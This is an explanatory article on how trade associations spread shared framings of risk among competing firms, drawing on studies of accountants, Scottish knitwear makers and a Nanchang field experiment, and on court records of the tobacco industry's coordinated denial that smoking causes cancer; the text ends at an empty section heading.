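# How trade associations spread ideas about risk among competing firms

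## What is a trade association, and what is a risk framing?

A trade association is an organization that firms in one industry, most of them competitors, fund and govern so that it can act for them collectively. Examples include the American Bankers Association and the American Chemistry Council, which a handful of sulphuric acid makers founded in 1872. In these associations, competing firms sit on the same committees, read the same statistics and often take the same position before lawmakers. They can also come to share a risk framing, which is an account of what in their business can hurt people, how to measure the danger, what would count as proof, and who ought to act. Tobacco, chemicals and banking have long records of how risk framings form and spread among rivals, and since 2023 the leading developers of artificial intelligence have been building industry bodies of their own.

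### Who pays, who votes and what the money buys

Membership in a trade association is voluntary. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes American trade associations as nonprofit organisations that are funded mostly by dues and fees and governed by boards of executives from the member firms. *Do Trade Associations Matter to Corporate Strategies?* (Hoberg and Neretina, 2024) reports that dues for a publicly traded company range from several thousand dollars to several hundred thousand. Using a commercial directory of national organisations, it estimates that the United States has 5,114 trade associations. Among those that report a budget, the median is $1.1 million and the average is $4.3 million. The typical association is therefore small, but a few, including the American Chemistry Council, spend more than $100 million a year.

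To identify members, Hoberg and Neretina searched archived copies of the associations' websites from 1999 to 2022 for the names of listed companies. In an average year, 48.5% of listed firms appeared on at least one site. The average firm appeared on 2.72 sites, and one company appeared on 63. There is no central register of members, so these figures assume that a firm is a member if its name appears. They miss members of associations that keep their lists private, and would wrongly count a firm that sponsored a conference without joining. Members tend to be larger and older than other firms, and joining raises their profits and markups.

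Trade associations often give members equal votes but charge them different dues. *Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026) draws on the governing documents of 112 American business associations, obtained from the tax authorities. Some 46% give each member one vote, and another 22% do so for full members while admitting other categories without a vote. Only about one in ten allocates votes in proportion to a member's size or payments. The sample is too patchy to represent all associations, but it shows that one firm, one vote is common. Of roughly a thousand associations with usable data on dues, 87% charge different members different amounts. Firms with seats on the boards are about eight and a half times as large, by total assets, as others in their industry. Small members have less influence than their votes suggest when losing two or three big members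 would wreck the budget.

Outsiders know trade associations for lobbying, but only 733 of the 1,695 that Egerod and colleagues traced through tax filings appeared in the federal lobbying register at any time between 1998 and 2019. Most of what associations do is more routine. They write standards, certify products, run training courses and hold meetings; of those that told the directory whether they meet, 99.4% said they do. They also collect statistics that no firm could gather alone. The American Bankers Association commissions a yearly survey of executive pay from an outside consultancy, which publishes only totals and trends. In *Trade Associations and Shared Industry Governance*, Cabezon, Hoberg and Neretina (2026) attribute this arrangement to competition law, because US regulators worry less about old, anonymous, aggregated figures than about rivals exchanging current ones. Some associations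 pay for scientific research into their members' products. Others buy publicity, as the Magazine Publishers of America did in 2005 with a $40 million campaign to persuade advertisers that magazine advertising still worked.

Lawton, Rajwani and Minto (2018), in *Why Trade Associations Matter*, add that associations help firms work out which problems they share and what those problems mean. The largest members usually have the most influence over this process. For the spread of ideas about risk, this shared interpretation may matter more than lobbying, since a company has to see something as a danger to the industry before it will pay anyone to lobby about it.

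Trade associations are easy to confuse with other kinds of organisation, such as self-regulatory organisations. These are also funded by their industry, but they write rules for firms and punish those that break them, usually under a government agency's supervision. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can fine American stockbroking firms or expel them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A trade association can seldom do more to punish a member than expel it, which means losing its dues. Few try to govern members' conduct. Around 2000, Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national associations in the United States had written codes of environmental practice for their members.

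A technical standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes specifications using experts from governments and universities as well as companies. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A developer consortium brings competing AI developers together to work on safety, security or standards. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Its members fund and govern it themselves, so it faces the same pressures as a trade association, whether or not it lobbies. One organisation may do several of these jobs. The American Petroleum Institute, for example, lobbies for oil companies and also writes engineering standards.

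### The four parts of a risk framing

A hazard is something that can do harm, while risk also includes how likely the harm is. *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, a chapter from the US National Academies, gives the example of two similar stretches of coast that suffer equally severe hurricanes, one every 20 years and the other every 200. The hazard is the same in both places, but the risk is ten times higher on the first.

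Framing is a term from the study of communication. Entman (2015), in *Framing*, a reissue of a 1993 article, defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them prominent to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its causes, moral judgement and remedy. What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes, because few people look for what is missing. Entman had news reports in mind, but disputes over industrial dangers depend more on instruments and evidence, so a framing of risk divides better into four parts: the hazard, the measure, the standard of proof, and the responsibility for acting.

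The choice of measure can determine whether an activity appears to be getting safer or more dangerous. *The Risk Game* (Slovic, 1997) gives the example of American coal mines, which between 1950 and 1970 became much safer when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous when measured by accidental deaths per employee. Both figures are correct, because output per miner rose faster than deaths per ton fell. A government that needs a given amount of coal has reason to prefer the count per ton, while a union leader has reason to prefer the count per employee.

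The way a risk is worded can change people's choices, even when they have relevant training. Slovic describes an experiment in which people imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. Some read the odds for each treatment as survival rates, such as 68% of surgical patients being alive after a year. Others read the same odds as death rates, such as 32% of surgical patients dying in the first year. Radiation was chosen by 18% of the first group and 44% of the second, and the difference was as large among doctors as among everyone else. Slovic concludes that defining risk is "an exercise in power", because whoever sets the definition largely settles which solution will look rational.

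Suppose a valve fails one night at a solvent factory. About 400 kilograms of vapour drift over the neighbouring streets before workers shut down the line. Twelve people complain of headaches, and nobody goes to hospital. It is the factory's ninth leak in four years. The industry's trade association and a residents' group each publish an account of the leak.

| Part of the framing | The trade association's account | The residents' account |
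|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A burst of vapour strong enough to poison someone on the spot | Years of breathing small amounts |
| Measure | The highest reading at the fence: a third of the legal limit for workers | The total that escaped: 2.6 tonnes in four years |
| Standard of proof | A diagnosed illness that a controlled study ties to the solvent | Headaches that follow the leaks, together with harm in laboratory animals |
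| Responsibility | The worker who skipped a valve check | The company, and the regulator that let it keep old valves |

Both accounts are factually accurate, but a reader of the association's account would conclude that one employee needs retraining, while a reader of the residents' account would conclude that the whole factory needs new valves. The parts of a framing also support one another. Someone who thinks the hazard is sudden poisoning will look at the highest reading and see no reason to add up nine leaks. The standard of proof has the largest effect. No study of twelve people with headaches could meet the association's standard, so under that standard the leak could never be shown to have harmed anyone.

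If every solvent maker in the country adopts the association's account, each competitor will have an explanation ready before inspectors arrive when a valve fails at its plant. If the association's reporting form also covers only the highest reading at the fence, then after some years nobody outside the companies, and perhaps nobody inside them, will have the figures needed to calculate a total.

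### Why rivals cooperate on risk

A solvent maker may help to explain away a rival's leak, even though it could advertise its own better valves instead. The usual explanation is that outsiders do not reliably tell the two firms apart. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) compares an industry's good name to a fishery that many boats share. This is called a reputation commons, a reputation that the firms of one industry hold together because outsiders cannot distinguish them, so that one firm's accident harms all. News of contaminated spinach cut the sales of every salad product, including those of firms with no contamination. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, shares in electric utilities generally lost value. American reactor operators then created a safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose founding chairman said,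 "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than those of the company with the faulty cars. Barnett and King's own study of accidents at chemical plants found the same kind of spillover.

Outsiders lump firms together partly because companies in one industry use similar equipment and methods, so a failure at one is some evidence about the rest, as Yue and Ingram point out in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*. Outsiders also lack the knowledge to tell good firms from bad, or would find it too costly to get, and they remember a single catastrophe out of proportion to how often catastrophes happen. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the whole energy industry's reputation fell by 25%.

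The effect depends on observers being unable to judge each firm on its own record, and it is stronger in some industries than in others. Nash observes that makers of chemicals, oil and wood pulp sell mostly to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents but rarely notices their products. A 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines, but patients feel the benefit of a drug themselves, and the drug industry kept a fairly good reputation. When Nash wrote, it had no plans for a code like the chemical makers'.

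When firms share a reputation, a firm that behaves well cannot easily escape it. Nike, Gap and Starbucks all drew protests over working conditions, although according to Yue and Ingram their conditions were better than their competitors'. Activists sometimes prefer such targets because a firm that cares about its reputation is more likely to give in. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, treats an industry's reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose quality depends on the worst contributor. On that view, the leading firms have a direct interest in how the worst firms behave, and a trade association is the obvious place to raise this with them.

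Cooperation of this sort breaks down easily because the members remain competitors. The discovery of a sweatshop in El Monte in 1995 embarrassed California's clothing makers, and some of them proposed an alliance against sweatshops. The others suspected them of seeking a competitive advantage, and the proposal failed. Even when members trust each other, economists expect problems from three sources.

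Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay to produce. For example, a small solvent maker stays out of the association and keeps its old valves, but still profits from the public calm that its rivals' new valves create. Adverse selection is the tendency of poor performers to join a scheme because membership hides how they perform, as when the factory with nine leaks is the most eager to display the association's safety badge. Moral hazard is the tendency of firms to take less care once membership or insurance shields them from the consequences. Once it has the badge, the same factory puts off its repairs, since its lawyers can cite the badge as evidence of care after the next leak. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the result as a "smoke screen", behind which careful and careless firms look alike.

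Scholars disagree about how serious these problems are. Many economists hold that a voluntary scheme will fail unless it can punish members, and competition law often limits the penalties that rivals may impose on one another. Other scholars, whose case King and Lenox also set out, think that embarrassment before one's peers, new professional norms and the copying of good practice can largely take the place of formal penalties. A very large company, such as DuPont, also has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may find improvement worth paying for even while smaller firms free-ride.

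All of this affects a safety programme more than a risk framing. A firm that skips new valves saves the money its rivals spend on them. Repeating the association's description of a leak costs almost nothing, and a firm that contradicts it gains little, since it may want the same description after an accident of its own. Rivals will therefore probably find it easier to agree on how to describe a danger than on how to reduce it, and either kind of agreement may repair the industry's reputation for a time.

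The shared description may still be true. The people who run the plants know them best, and Yun (2026) notes in *Trade Associations, Group Boycotts, and the Collective Use of Market Power* that associations can correct gaps in information by pooling what their members know. A pooled set of accident reports may reveal a fault that no single company would have noticed. The same committee may also settle on a measure because it keeps the regulator away. An accurate framing and a self-serving one can look much alike when they are published. Telling them apart requires knowing what the members privately believed at the time and whether outsiders with access to the figures reached the same conclusion. Enough of both kinds of evidence has emerged to make the comparison for tobacco, chemicals and banking.

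## How does a view of risk pass from one competitor to another?

Employees of firms in the same trade association write documents together, exchange figures, meet, change jobs and take advice from the same few specialists. A view of risk can spread in any of these ways, so every solvent maker in a country might explain a leak in the same words without anyone having ordered it.

### The routes through an association

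Drafting a common text is probably the most important way a view of risk passes between competitors. To write one, members have to agree on the meaning of words that each had used loosely, such as whether a "leak" is any escape of vapour or only one above a certain weight. Each firm then copies the definition into its manuals, and employees who never heard the argument learn the definition as fact.

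It matters who sits on the drafting committee. Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings (2002), in *Theorizing Change*, traced how Canadian accountants' institutes changed their idea of what an accountant does. The national institute set up a ten-member planning committee in 1984, and the eight largest firms held four of the seats. Regional firms held one, although more than nine in ten accounting firms in Alberta, the province studied, had fewer than five professionals. Those who wrote the institutes' reports told the researchers they had chosen their phrases with great care.

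Pooling data and research spreads views of risk less visibly. A firm that sends in its accident figures has to use the association's categories, and its managers then judge themselves against the industry average they get back. A plant slightly better than average can look safe even if the average is bad. A jointly funded study gives every member the same evidence, with the same gaps.

At association meetings, a manager with a poor safety record has to sit beside people who know about it. Their disapproval can raise standards, but it can also punish dissent, since it may fall on a manager who neglected the valves or on one whose chemist has just published a paper that is awkward for the industry.

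Staff, consultants and lawyers who serve several firms can pass a view of risk between competitors that never meet. A law firm that defends four makers of solvents has good reason to give all of them the same advice, because an opponent can quote one client's admission against the other three.

Membership conditions have the most force where a firm cannot work without belonging. Canada's chartered accountants had to join their provincial institute, which licensed, trained and disciplined them. A trade association has less power over its members, unless customers or insurers start to insist on membership. Training also reaches members unevenly. The largest accounting firms taught their own staff, so the institute's courses mostly influenced people in small firms. The large firms, however, had the most say over what the institute announced.

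Finally, an association can speak for all its members. The big accounting firms were strong enough to leave their institutes, and interviews suggested that they stayed partly because an argument from the whole profession looked less self-serving than one from its richest members. Having a single spokesman also affects opinion inside the firms, because an employee who doubts the agreed account has to contradict the whole industry and not just a manager, which takes more nerve.

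### Three pressures to be alike

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) offer a broader theory of why organisations in one field come to resemble each other. In *The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields*, a reprint of their 1983 article, they argue that managers make their organisations more alike even as they try to change them. They attribute this to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organisation depends, such as a funder or a regulator. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn common standards in training and take them from job to job.

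All three acted on WNET, the New York public television station that Harrison (2024) uses as an example in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. The Reagan administration had cut the station's government funding, and its managers had to avoid upsetting critics in Washington. They brought in consultants, who DiMaggio and Powell say spread a few standard models across the country, much as Johnny Appleseed spread apple trees. The consultants recommended replacing WNET's many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, and the station came to look like any other broadcaster.

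The theory is about how organisations are structured, and a station can change its structure without anyone there changing their mind. Still, it fits risk fairly well. Many hazards are uncertain enough to make copying attractive, and a manager who adopts the industry's usual measure and turns out to be wrong will at least have made the same mistake as others. King and Lenox described three substitutes for formal penalties, embarrassment, professional norms and copying, which correspond to the theory's three pressures. A trade association has little coercive power of its own, so it usually has to rely on someone else's, for instance by persuading a regulator to write the association's measure into a rule.

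### How an association makes a new view acceptable

A view does not spread just because some members already hold it. In 1977 Canadian accounting firms mainly did audits, tax and insolvency work. By 1997 their institutes were advertising accountants as general business advisers and endorsing firms that could combine accountants, lawyers and consultants. Greenwood and colleagues traced the change using twenty years of annual reports, committee papers and advertisements, and 25 interviews.

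The first attempt to promote the wider kind of firm failed. In 1981 a committee in Alberta recommended it as desirable and historically inevitable, but did not say what problem it would solve. The institute's council was indifferent, and the committee's chairman later said that the report "sank without a trace". The planning committee that reported in 1986 instead warned all members that their profession faced fundamental change and would suffer if it stood still. It also reassured them that the core of their work would stay the same and only the outer edge would change.

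Small firms remained doubtful. In a survey for a 1989 report, 53% of respondents worried that competition was overriding professional standards. The institutes responded by talking about service and integrity, and hardly mentioned market share. By 1996 a national task force was defining the profession by its objectivity and expertise, and no longer by a particular body of knowledge, so almost any kind of advice could fit the definition.

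Greenwood and colleagues call this work theorisation, which means naming a failing that affects everyone and justifying the remedy. The institutes justified the remedy here by appealing to values that members already held. The largest firms were already building the new kind of firm, and the institutes made it respectable. Making it respectable took almost two decades, even though the most powerful members wanted it.

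A committee that wants its members to see a hazard differently faces the same two tasks. Engineers will probably accept a lower exposure limit more readily if it is presented as good engineering than as a way to avoid lawsuits, whatever the board's real reason for adopting it. The accountants' case was easy because small firms could carry on as before while the big ones expanded, whereas a new view of a hazard may oblige some members to replace expensive equipment. Outsiders were harder to persuade, and the large firms apparently failed to convince Arthur Levitt, who then chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

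### The knitwear makers of Hawick

Competitors can also come to share a view of the world without any campaign. Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller (1989), in *Competitive Groups as Cognitive Communities*, studied 17 makers of expensive knitted jumpers and cardigans, most in Scotland and many in the small town of Hawick. They interviewed top managers at about a third of the firms over six months and compared the answers with industry data.

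The managers largely agreed that their customers were the richest 2 to 5% of people in any country, that recessions hardly affected demand, that Scottish firms were poor at high fashion, and that their only real competitors were each other. Yet British firms sold less than a third as much knitwear as Italian ones, and the Scottish group accounted for only about 3% of European trade. The managers saw the Italian firms as part of a different industry. One described a Hong Kong firm that had copied his company's garments stitch for stitch, but he played down the threat because the copyists had missed some details.

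The managers learned about the market from sales agents, design consultants, trips abroad and one another, through trade associations and local acquaintance, rather than from systematic market research. They picked agents whose other lines suited a classic image. Those agents sold to shops with traditional stock, and the shops served customers who already liked traditional clothes. This network filtered out nearly everyone who might have contradicted the managers' beliefs, so the news that came back confirmed them. An association that collects accident reports only from its own members, on its own form, could filter news about hazards in the same way.

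Members also enforced the group's views. They disapproved of price-cutting, and several managers spoke with disdain of larger firms that had expanded into cotton golf sweaters.

The firms did not need to talk to arrive at a common view. Porac, Thomas and colleagues (1995), in *Rivalry and the Industry Model of Scottish Knitwear Producers*, argue that a shared model of an industry forms as firms watch each other's actions and position their products accordingly. In a retrospective with the same title as the 1989 study, Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller (2011) noted that the Scottish industry had declined continually in the twenty years since. Many things can ruin a textile industry, so the decline does not prove that the shared belief was wrong. But people who heard mostly from buyers of classic cardigans were badly placed to notice threats from elsewhere.

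### An experiment with 2,820 Chinese firms

Observers of an existing industry can rarely tell whether its firms influenced one another. To address this, Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, created business associations and chose the members at random. In summer 2013, working with a government department in the Chinese city of Nanchang, they invited firms less than about three years old to join. Around 5,400 were interested. They sampled 2,820 of these, with an average of 36 employees, and randomly placed 1,500 in groups of about ten. They told the other 1,320 that there was no room.

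The groups met monthly for a year. Typically the managers toured one member's premises and then talked for hours about borrowing, suppliers, hiring and government policy. Average attendance was 87%, helped by an official certificate for managers who came to at least ten of the twelve meetings.

By the end of the year, sales in the meeting groups had risen 8.1% more than sales in the control group, and a year later the gap was 10.3%. Management practice scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Cai and Szeidl estimate that the average firm's gain in profit was about twice the cost of the programme, including the managers' time. Firms randomly assigned to groups with larger peers grew faster than other participants.

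A smaller experiment inside the large one matters more for the spread of ideas. In February 2014 the researchers phoned and texted randomly chosen managers about two little-known opportunities. One was a government grant of up to 200,000 yuan, about $32,000, open to any firm in the region. The other was a savings product for the manager's own money that paid almost 7% a year, when comparable products paid 4 to 5%. In each group, they told none, half or 80% of the members. The grant could strengthen a competitor's business, while the savings product could only enrich the competitor's owner.

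Both tips spread. Managers whom the researchers had not told were 29 percentage points more likely to apply for the grant, and 35 points more likely to apply for the savings product, if at least one colleague in their group had been informed. The researchers then split the groups by how many members competed with one another.

| Increase in applications from having an informed group member | Groups with fewer competitors | Groups with more competitors |
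|---|---|---|
| Government grant for the firm | 41 points | 20 points |
| Savings product for the manager | 34 points | 36 points |

Competition roughly halved the spread of the grant tip and made no difference to the savings tip. Managers in competitive groups therefore seem to have withheld information that might help a rival, rather than simply talking less, though some of it still got through. Cai and Szeidl cite a separate experiment in Ghana in which a new weaving technique also spread less where competition was stronger.

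Regular contact also seems to have built trust. The researchers sent 466 of the managers to a single meeting with people from other groups. In later surveys, these managers reported that about two more people from their regular group than from the one-off meeting had referred business to them. In a hypothetical trust game, they were also willing to hand several times as much money to a member of their regular group as to someone from the one-off meeting.

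The experiment used small, young firms that had volunteered to join, and its tips were about a grant and savings rather than danger. Even so, the pattern fits the expectation that rivals will agree more easily on how to describe a danger than on how to reduce it. An agreed description is like the savings tip, and a cheaper way to stop valves leaking is like the grant tip. Firms may still share such a method if they fear that a rival's accident will hurt them too, a motive the experiment did not test.

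### What agreement among competitors is worth

When competing firms give similar estimates of a danger, the strength of that evidence depends on whether they could all have made the same mistake. In an invented example, five solvent makers each estimate the highest concentration of vapour that workers can safely breathe. Their figures are 74, 86, 79, 83 and 78 parts per million, and their trade association publishes the average, 80. The true figure is 50. All five companies' toxicologists relied on one animal study that put the safe level 30 too high, and each added a small error of their own. Averaging cancels the small errors but leaves the shared error of 30.

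The correlation ρ measures how far the errors overlap, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. Suppose that n judgments are equally reliable, that each has an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides the private variance by n but leaves the shared variance alone, so the average has variance

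σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

An average of m independent judgments would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five firms' judgments at ρ = 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent judgments. The 0.8 is only illustrative, since nobody can observe an industry's ρ directly. The table gives the result for other values of ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 5 firms are worth | 20 firms are worth | Upper limit for any number of firms |
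|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

When members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, a sixth member adds almost nothing. An outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise the group's total from the equivalent of about 1.2 independent judgments to 2.2, provided that whoever combines the estimates gives the outsider's enough weight. The same arithmetic applies to banks that measure their risks with similar models.

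Pooling still helps a great deal when most errors are not shared. Twenty plants that keep separate accident records, with a correlation of only 0.05 between their errors, provide about as much information as ten independent sources. But discussion can raise the correlation, so firms that write down their estimates before they meet give the association more information than firms that agree on a number in the meeting. The formula also assumes that a shared error is equally likely to be too high or too low. If every member profits from a high limit, the shared error will probably be too high, and a larger membership will only make the wrong figure look more certain.

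### Telling transmission from common cause

Competitors may agree without having influenced each other. Porac and colleagues distinguish direct imitation, in which firms exchange ideas, from indirect imitation, in which they face similar problems that have only a few solutions. For views of risk, the usual common causes are shared hazards, regulators and advisers. For example, solvent makers who all fit alarms in the same year may all have received the same letter from an inspector.

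A fair test compares members of the association with similar firms outside it that handle the same chemical under the same regulator. If both groups change their view at the same time, the association probably did little. If members change soon after the association circulates a draft, and the others change later or never, the better explanation is that the association spread the view. Firms that already hold a view are more likely to join a body that promotes it, so the comparison has to track members' views before and after they join.

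What the firms agree on can also help show where their view came from. Several companies may each work out the correct answer, but companies that share a peculiar mistake, an odd phrase or the same missing category almost certainly have a common source. That source may be an adviser, in which case it matters who hired them. A toxicologist whom the association paid to brief its members is part of the association's influence. If each firm separately hired the best-known consultancy, they might have agreed even without an association.

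Only the Nanchang experiment clearly passes such a test, because the researchers chose at random who heard the tips. The Hawick managers shared family ties, schooling and a favourite yarn supplier as well as trade associations, and nobody could separate the effects. In Alberta, the big accounting firms were already moving under pressure from clients and competitors before the institutes endorsed the change. The records there do show how the institutes came to justify the change.

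The most direct evidence of where an industry's view of a danger came from is what each firm's own scientists and managers wrote before the common text existed. If their conclusions differed from one another or from the text, and the firms then all adopted the text, facing the same hazard cannot easily explain their agreement. Companies seldom publish such papers, and outsiders have mostly obtained them through lawsuits.

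## How did rival tobacco companies come to defend one account of smoking and cancer?

Lawsuits have exposed the private views of tobacco companies more fully than those of almost any other industry. By 2008, more than 47 million pages of their internal documents had become public (*Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone, 2008). In 1999, the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two of their joint bodies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organised crime. It put many of these documents before a judge in a nine-month trial that produced almost 14,000 exhibits.

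Two later documents summarise that evidence. The first is the D.C. Circuit's 2009 ruling on the companies' appeal, *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al*. The second is *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief that Department of Justice lawyers wrote for the Supreme Court in 2010. The brief comes from the winning side, but it mostly quotes the trial judge's findings, which the companies told the appeals court they were not challenging. The record has gaps because company employees and lawyers destroyed some documents.

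### The bargain of 1953

Surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a landmark medical article confirmed the link in 1950. In December 1953 the presidents of American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds met to agree on a response. They hired a public relations firm headed by John Hill, who advised them to fund science instead of avoiding it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 study, the aim was to publicize the views of scientists who doubted the link.

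The companies also agreed not to compete on safety. According to the public relations firm's planning memo, none would suggest its cigarettes were less risky than the others', or claim that filters, toasting, finer tobacco or extra length made a brand "less likely to cause you-know-what".

On 4 January 1954, rival tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They accepted people's health as a basic responsibility, said they believed their products were not injurious, and promised to fund research by scientists of unimpeachable integrity. For more than forty years afterwards, the industry maintained that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and that more research was needed.

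The first of those claims had some basis in 1954. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she found that the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement. The companies kept to their position even as it became harder to defend each year. Reynolds publicly called the link between smoking and disease an "open controversy" 28 years after its own scientists had called it well established that smoke contained carcinogens.

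The industry's account had all four parts of a risk framing, and the companies' own papers and witnesses contradicted each part.

| Part of the framing | What the companies told the public | What their own staff understood |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Cigarettes do not injure health, and nicotine does not addict | Smoking causes disease, and nicotine is addictive |
| Measure | The tar and nicotine levels advertised for "low tar" brands | Smokers of these brands puff more often and inhale more deeply, so they take in no less tar |
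| Standard of proof | Someone must find the ingredient in smoke that causes disease in people | Population studies and the chemistry of smoke are already convincing |
| Responsibility | Scientists should finish the research, and smoking is a custom for adults | The companies design cigarettes to create and sustain addiction |

As with the solvent leak, the standard of proof mattered most. Population studies compare disease rates among smokers and non-smokers, so they cannot single out one ingredient, and no number of them would have met the industry's test. Funding more research made the industry's call for more research look sincere. It also helped keep customers. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the appearance of uncertainty gave smokers a "psychological crutch" to keep smoking.

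William Farone, a scientist who spent 18 years at Philip Morris, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who denied that smoking caused disease. He said that when he discussed the evidence with executives, they asked how the company should respond and did not dispute its validity. By the 1970s, at least, many of the people defending the industry's account did not believe it.

### One body for science, another for politics

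The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 to fund the promised research, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. In the late 1950s they added the Tobacco Institute, which handled lobbying and publicity. The institute could then cite research from what looked like a separate scientific body. (AI developers have also separated some of their joint safety work from their lobbying.)

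Member companies paid the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million over its lifetime, and their chief executives sat on its executive committee, which had the final say over its public statements. The Institute issued press releases that denied any link between smoking and disease and tried to discredit public health officials. It also ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge", and the industry's joint bodies trained representatives of competing firms in the agreed message.

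The Council for Tobacco Research funded scientists, but company lawyers directed some of its programmes, known as "special projects", and chose them to produce favourable results and witnesses for lawsuits. The companies then quoted these scientists as if they were disinterested. The two bodies were also not fully separate, since the same manufacturers staffed both boards with their executives and the research committee issued its own press releases. In a 1957 release, the committee said scientists had generally concluded that benzpyrene, a carcinogen, could not cause cancer in the form found in cigarette smoke.

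The companies later reused this arrangement for secondhand smoke. They created the Center for Indoor Air Research, whose influential papers did not mention its connection to the industry. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco also funded a supposed learned society on indoor air, and the Tobacco Institute's law firm ran it and processed its bills to hide where the money came from.

William Kloepfer, who ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, warned its president that a court might find the industry was making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

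### Why nobody advertised a safer cigarette

A company with a better filter would normally advertise it. Suppose smokers buy 400 billion cigarettes a year and one company sells a fifth of them, or 80 billion. The company announces that its new filter lowers the risk of cancer. The news frightens a tenth of smokers into quitting, but the company's share of the remaining market rises to a quarter, so it sells 90 billion. Its rivals then advertise filters of their own. The company's share falls back to a fifth and it sells 72 billion, fewer than before the announcement.

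These figures are invented, but they show why the companies needed an agreement. A company could gain for a while by speaking first, but all of them would lose once everyone had spoken. The threat of lawsuits made speaking out even less attractive. A company that called its new brand safer would be admitting that its older brands were dangerous, and smokers with cancer could quote the admission against every manufacturer. The Tobacco Institute's executive committee warned that if any company acted in its own interest, especially in advertising, "obvious vulnerability would be the result".

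Over time the companies found a way to suggest that some cigarettes were safer without admitting that smoking was dangerous. They marketed "light" and "low tar" cigarettes to smokers who were worried about their health, although by the late 1960s and early 1970s they knew these were unlikely to be any safer. The companies competed for these smokers through advertising while their official position stayed the same.

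The companies may also have agreed to limit what they learned. In a 1968 memo, Helmut Wakeham, the director of research at Philip Morris, urged the company to do biological research on its own products, partly to counter the conclusions of public health studies. SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development* reports that he alluded strongly to a rumoured "gentleman's agreement" among the major companies not to do such research in-house. This would have kept damaging results out of every company's files. But a rumour in a memo is weak evidence, and the trial record shows that the companies' scientists studied smoking and health continually. If there was an agreement, either it covered only certain kinds of experiment or the companies did not keep to it.

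The government also alleged that the manufacturers had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes, but Kessler ruled that it had not proved this. The 1953 agreement discouraged companies from advertising a safer cigarette, but the evidence did not show that they had one and refused to sell it.

### Operation Berkshire

In 1977 seven chief executives, including those of Philip Morris, British American Tobacco, R.J. Reynolds and Imperial, extended the industry's common position abroad under the code name Operation Berkshire. They founded the International Committee on Smoking Issues (ICOSI), whose members agreed to describe smoking and health as a "controversy", to resist warning labels that implied smoking caused disease, and to "hold the line" on what they admitted to their governments. A British American Tobacco document described the purpose as throwing up a "smoke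 screen".

ICOSI kept a low profile, partly to avoid the attention of competition authorities, and worked through national manufacturers' associations. When ministers proposed a new rule, the local association responded with arguments that ICOSI had supplied. There were about nine of these associations in early 1978, and by 1984 ICOSI's successor, INFOTAB, had 69 members operating in 57 countries. The same few multinationals had therefore organised the arguments that many governments heard from what looked like separate national industries.

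McDaniel and her colleagues, who reconstructed this history from about 1,000 documents, also found disagreement inside ICOSI. Its working party on medical research criticised several position papers as biased and inaccurate, and called the plan to pursue only research with favourable results "unethical" and "downright stupid". ICOSI's board disbanded the working party in September 1979. Gallaher, a British manufacturer, left ICOSI the following year, citing the time that membership took. Legal fears helped to keep the companies silent, but also made some of them nervous about joint statements. Imperial worried that such statements about health would weaken its defence in future lawsuits.

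ICOSI also chose which evidence to share. It hired a British consultancy to study cigarette advertising and consumption, and the consultants found no significant relationship between the two, which suited the industry. They also found that higher prices reduced smoking, and they refused to drop that finding. ICOSI decided not to give the price findings to the European Commission, in case governments responded by raising prices.

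ICOSI turned down early requests to write a voluntary marketing code because it feared trouble with competition law. Associations overseen by INFOTAB later wrote advertising codes in the United Arab Emirates and West Africa to forestall stricter bans. This is pre-emption by self-regulation, which means adopting a voluntary code to make a law less likely or weaker.

### What broke the common front

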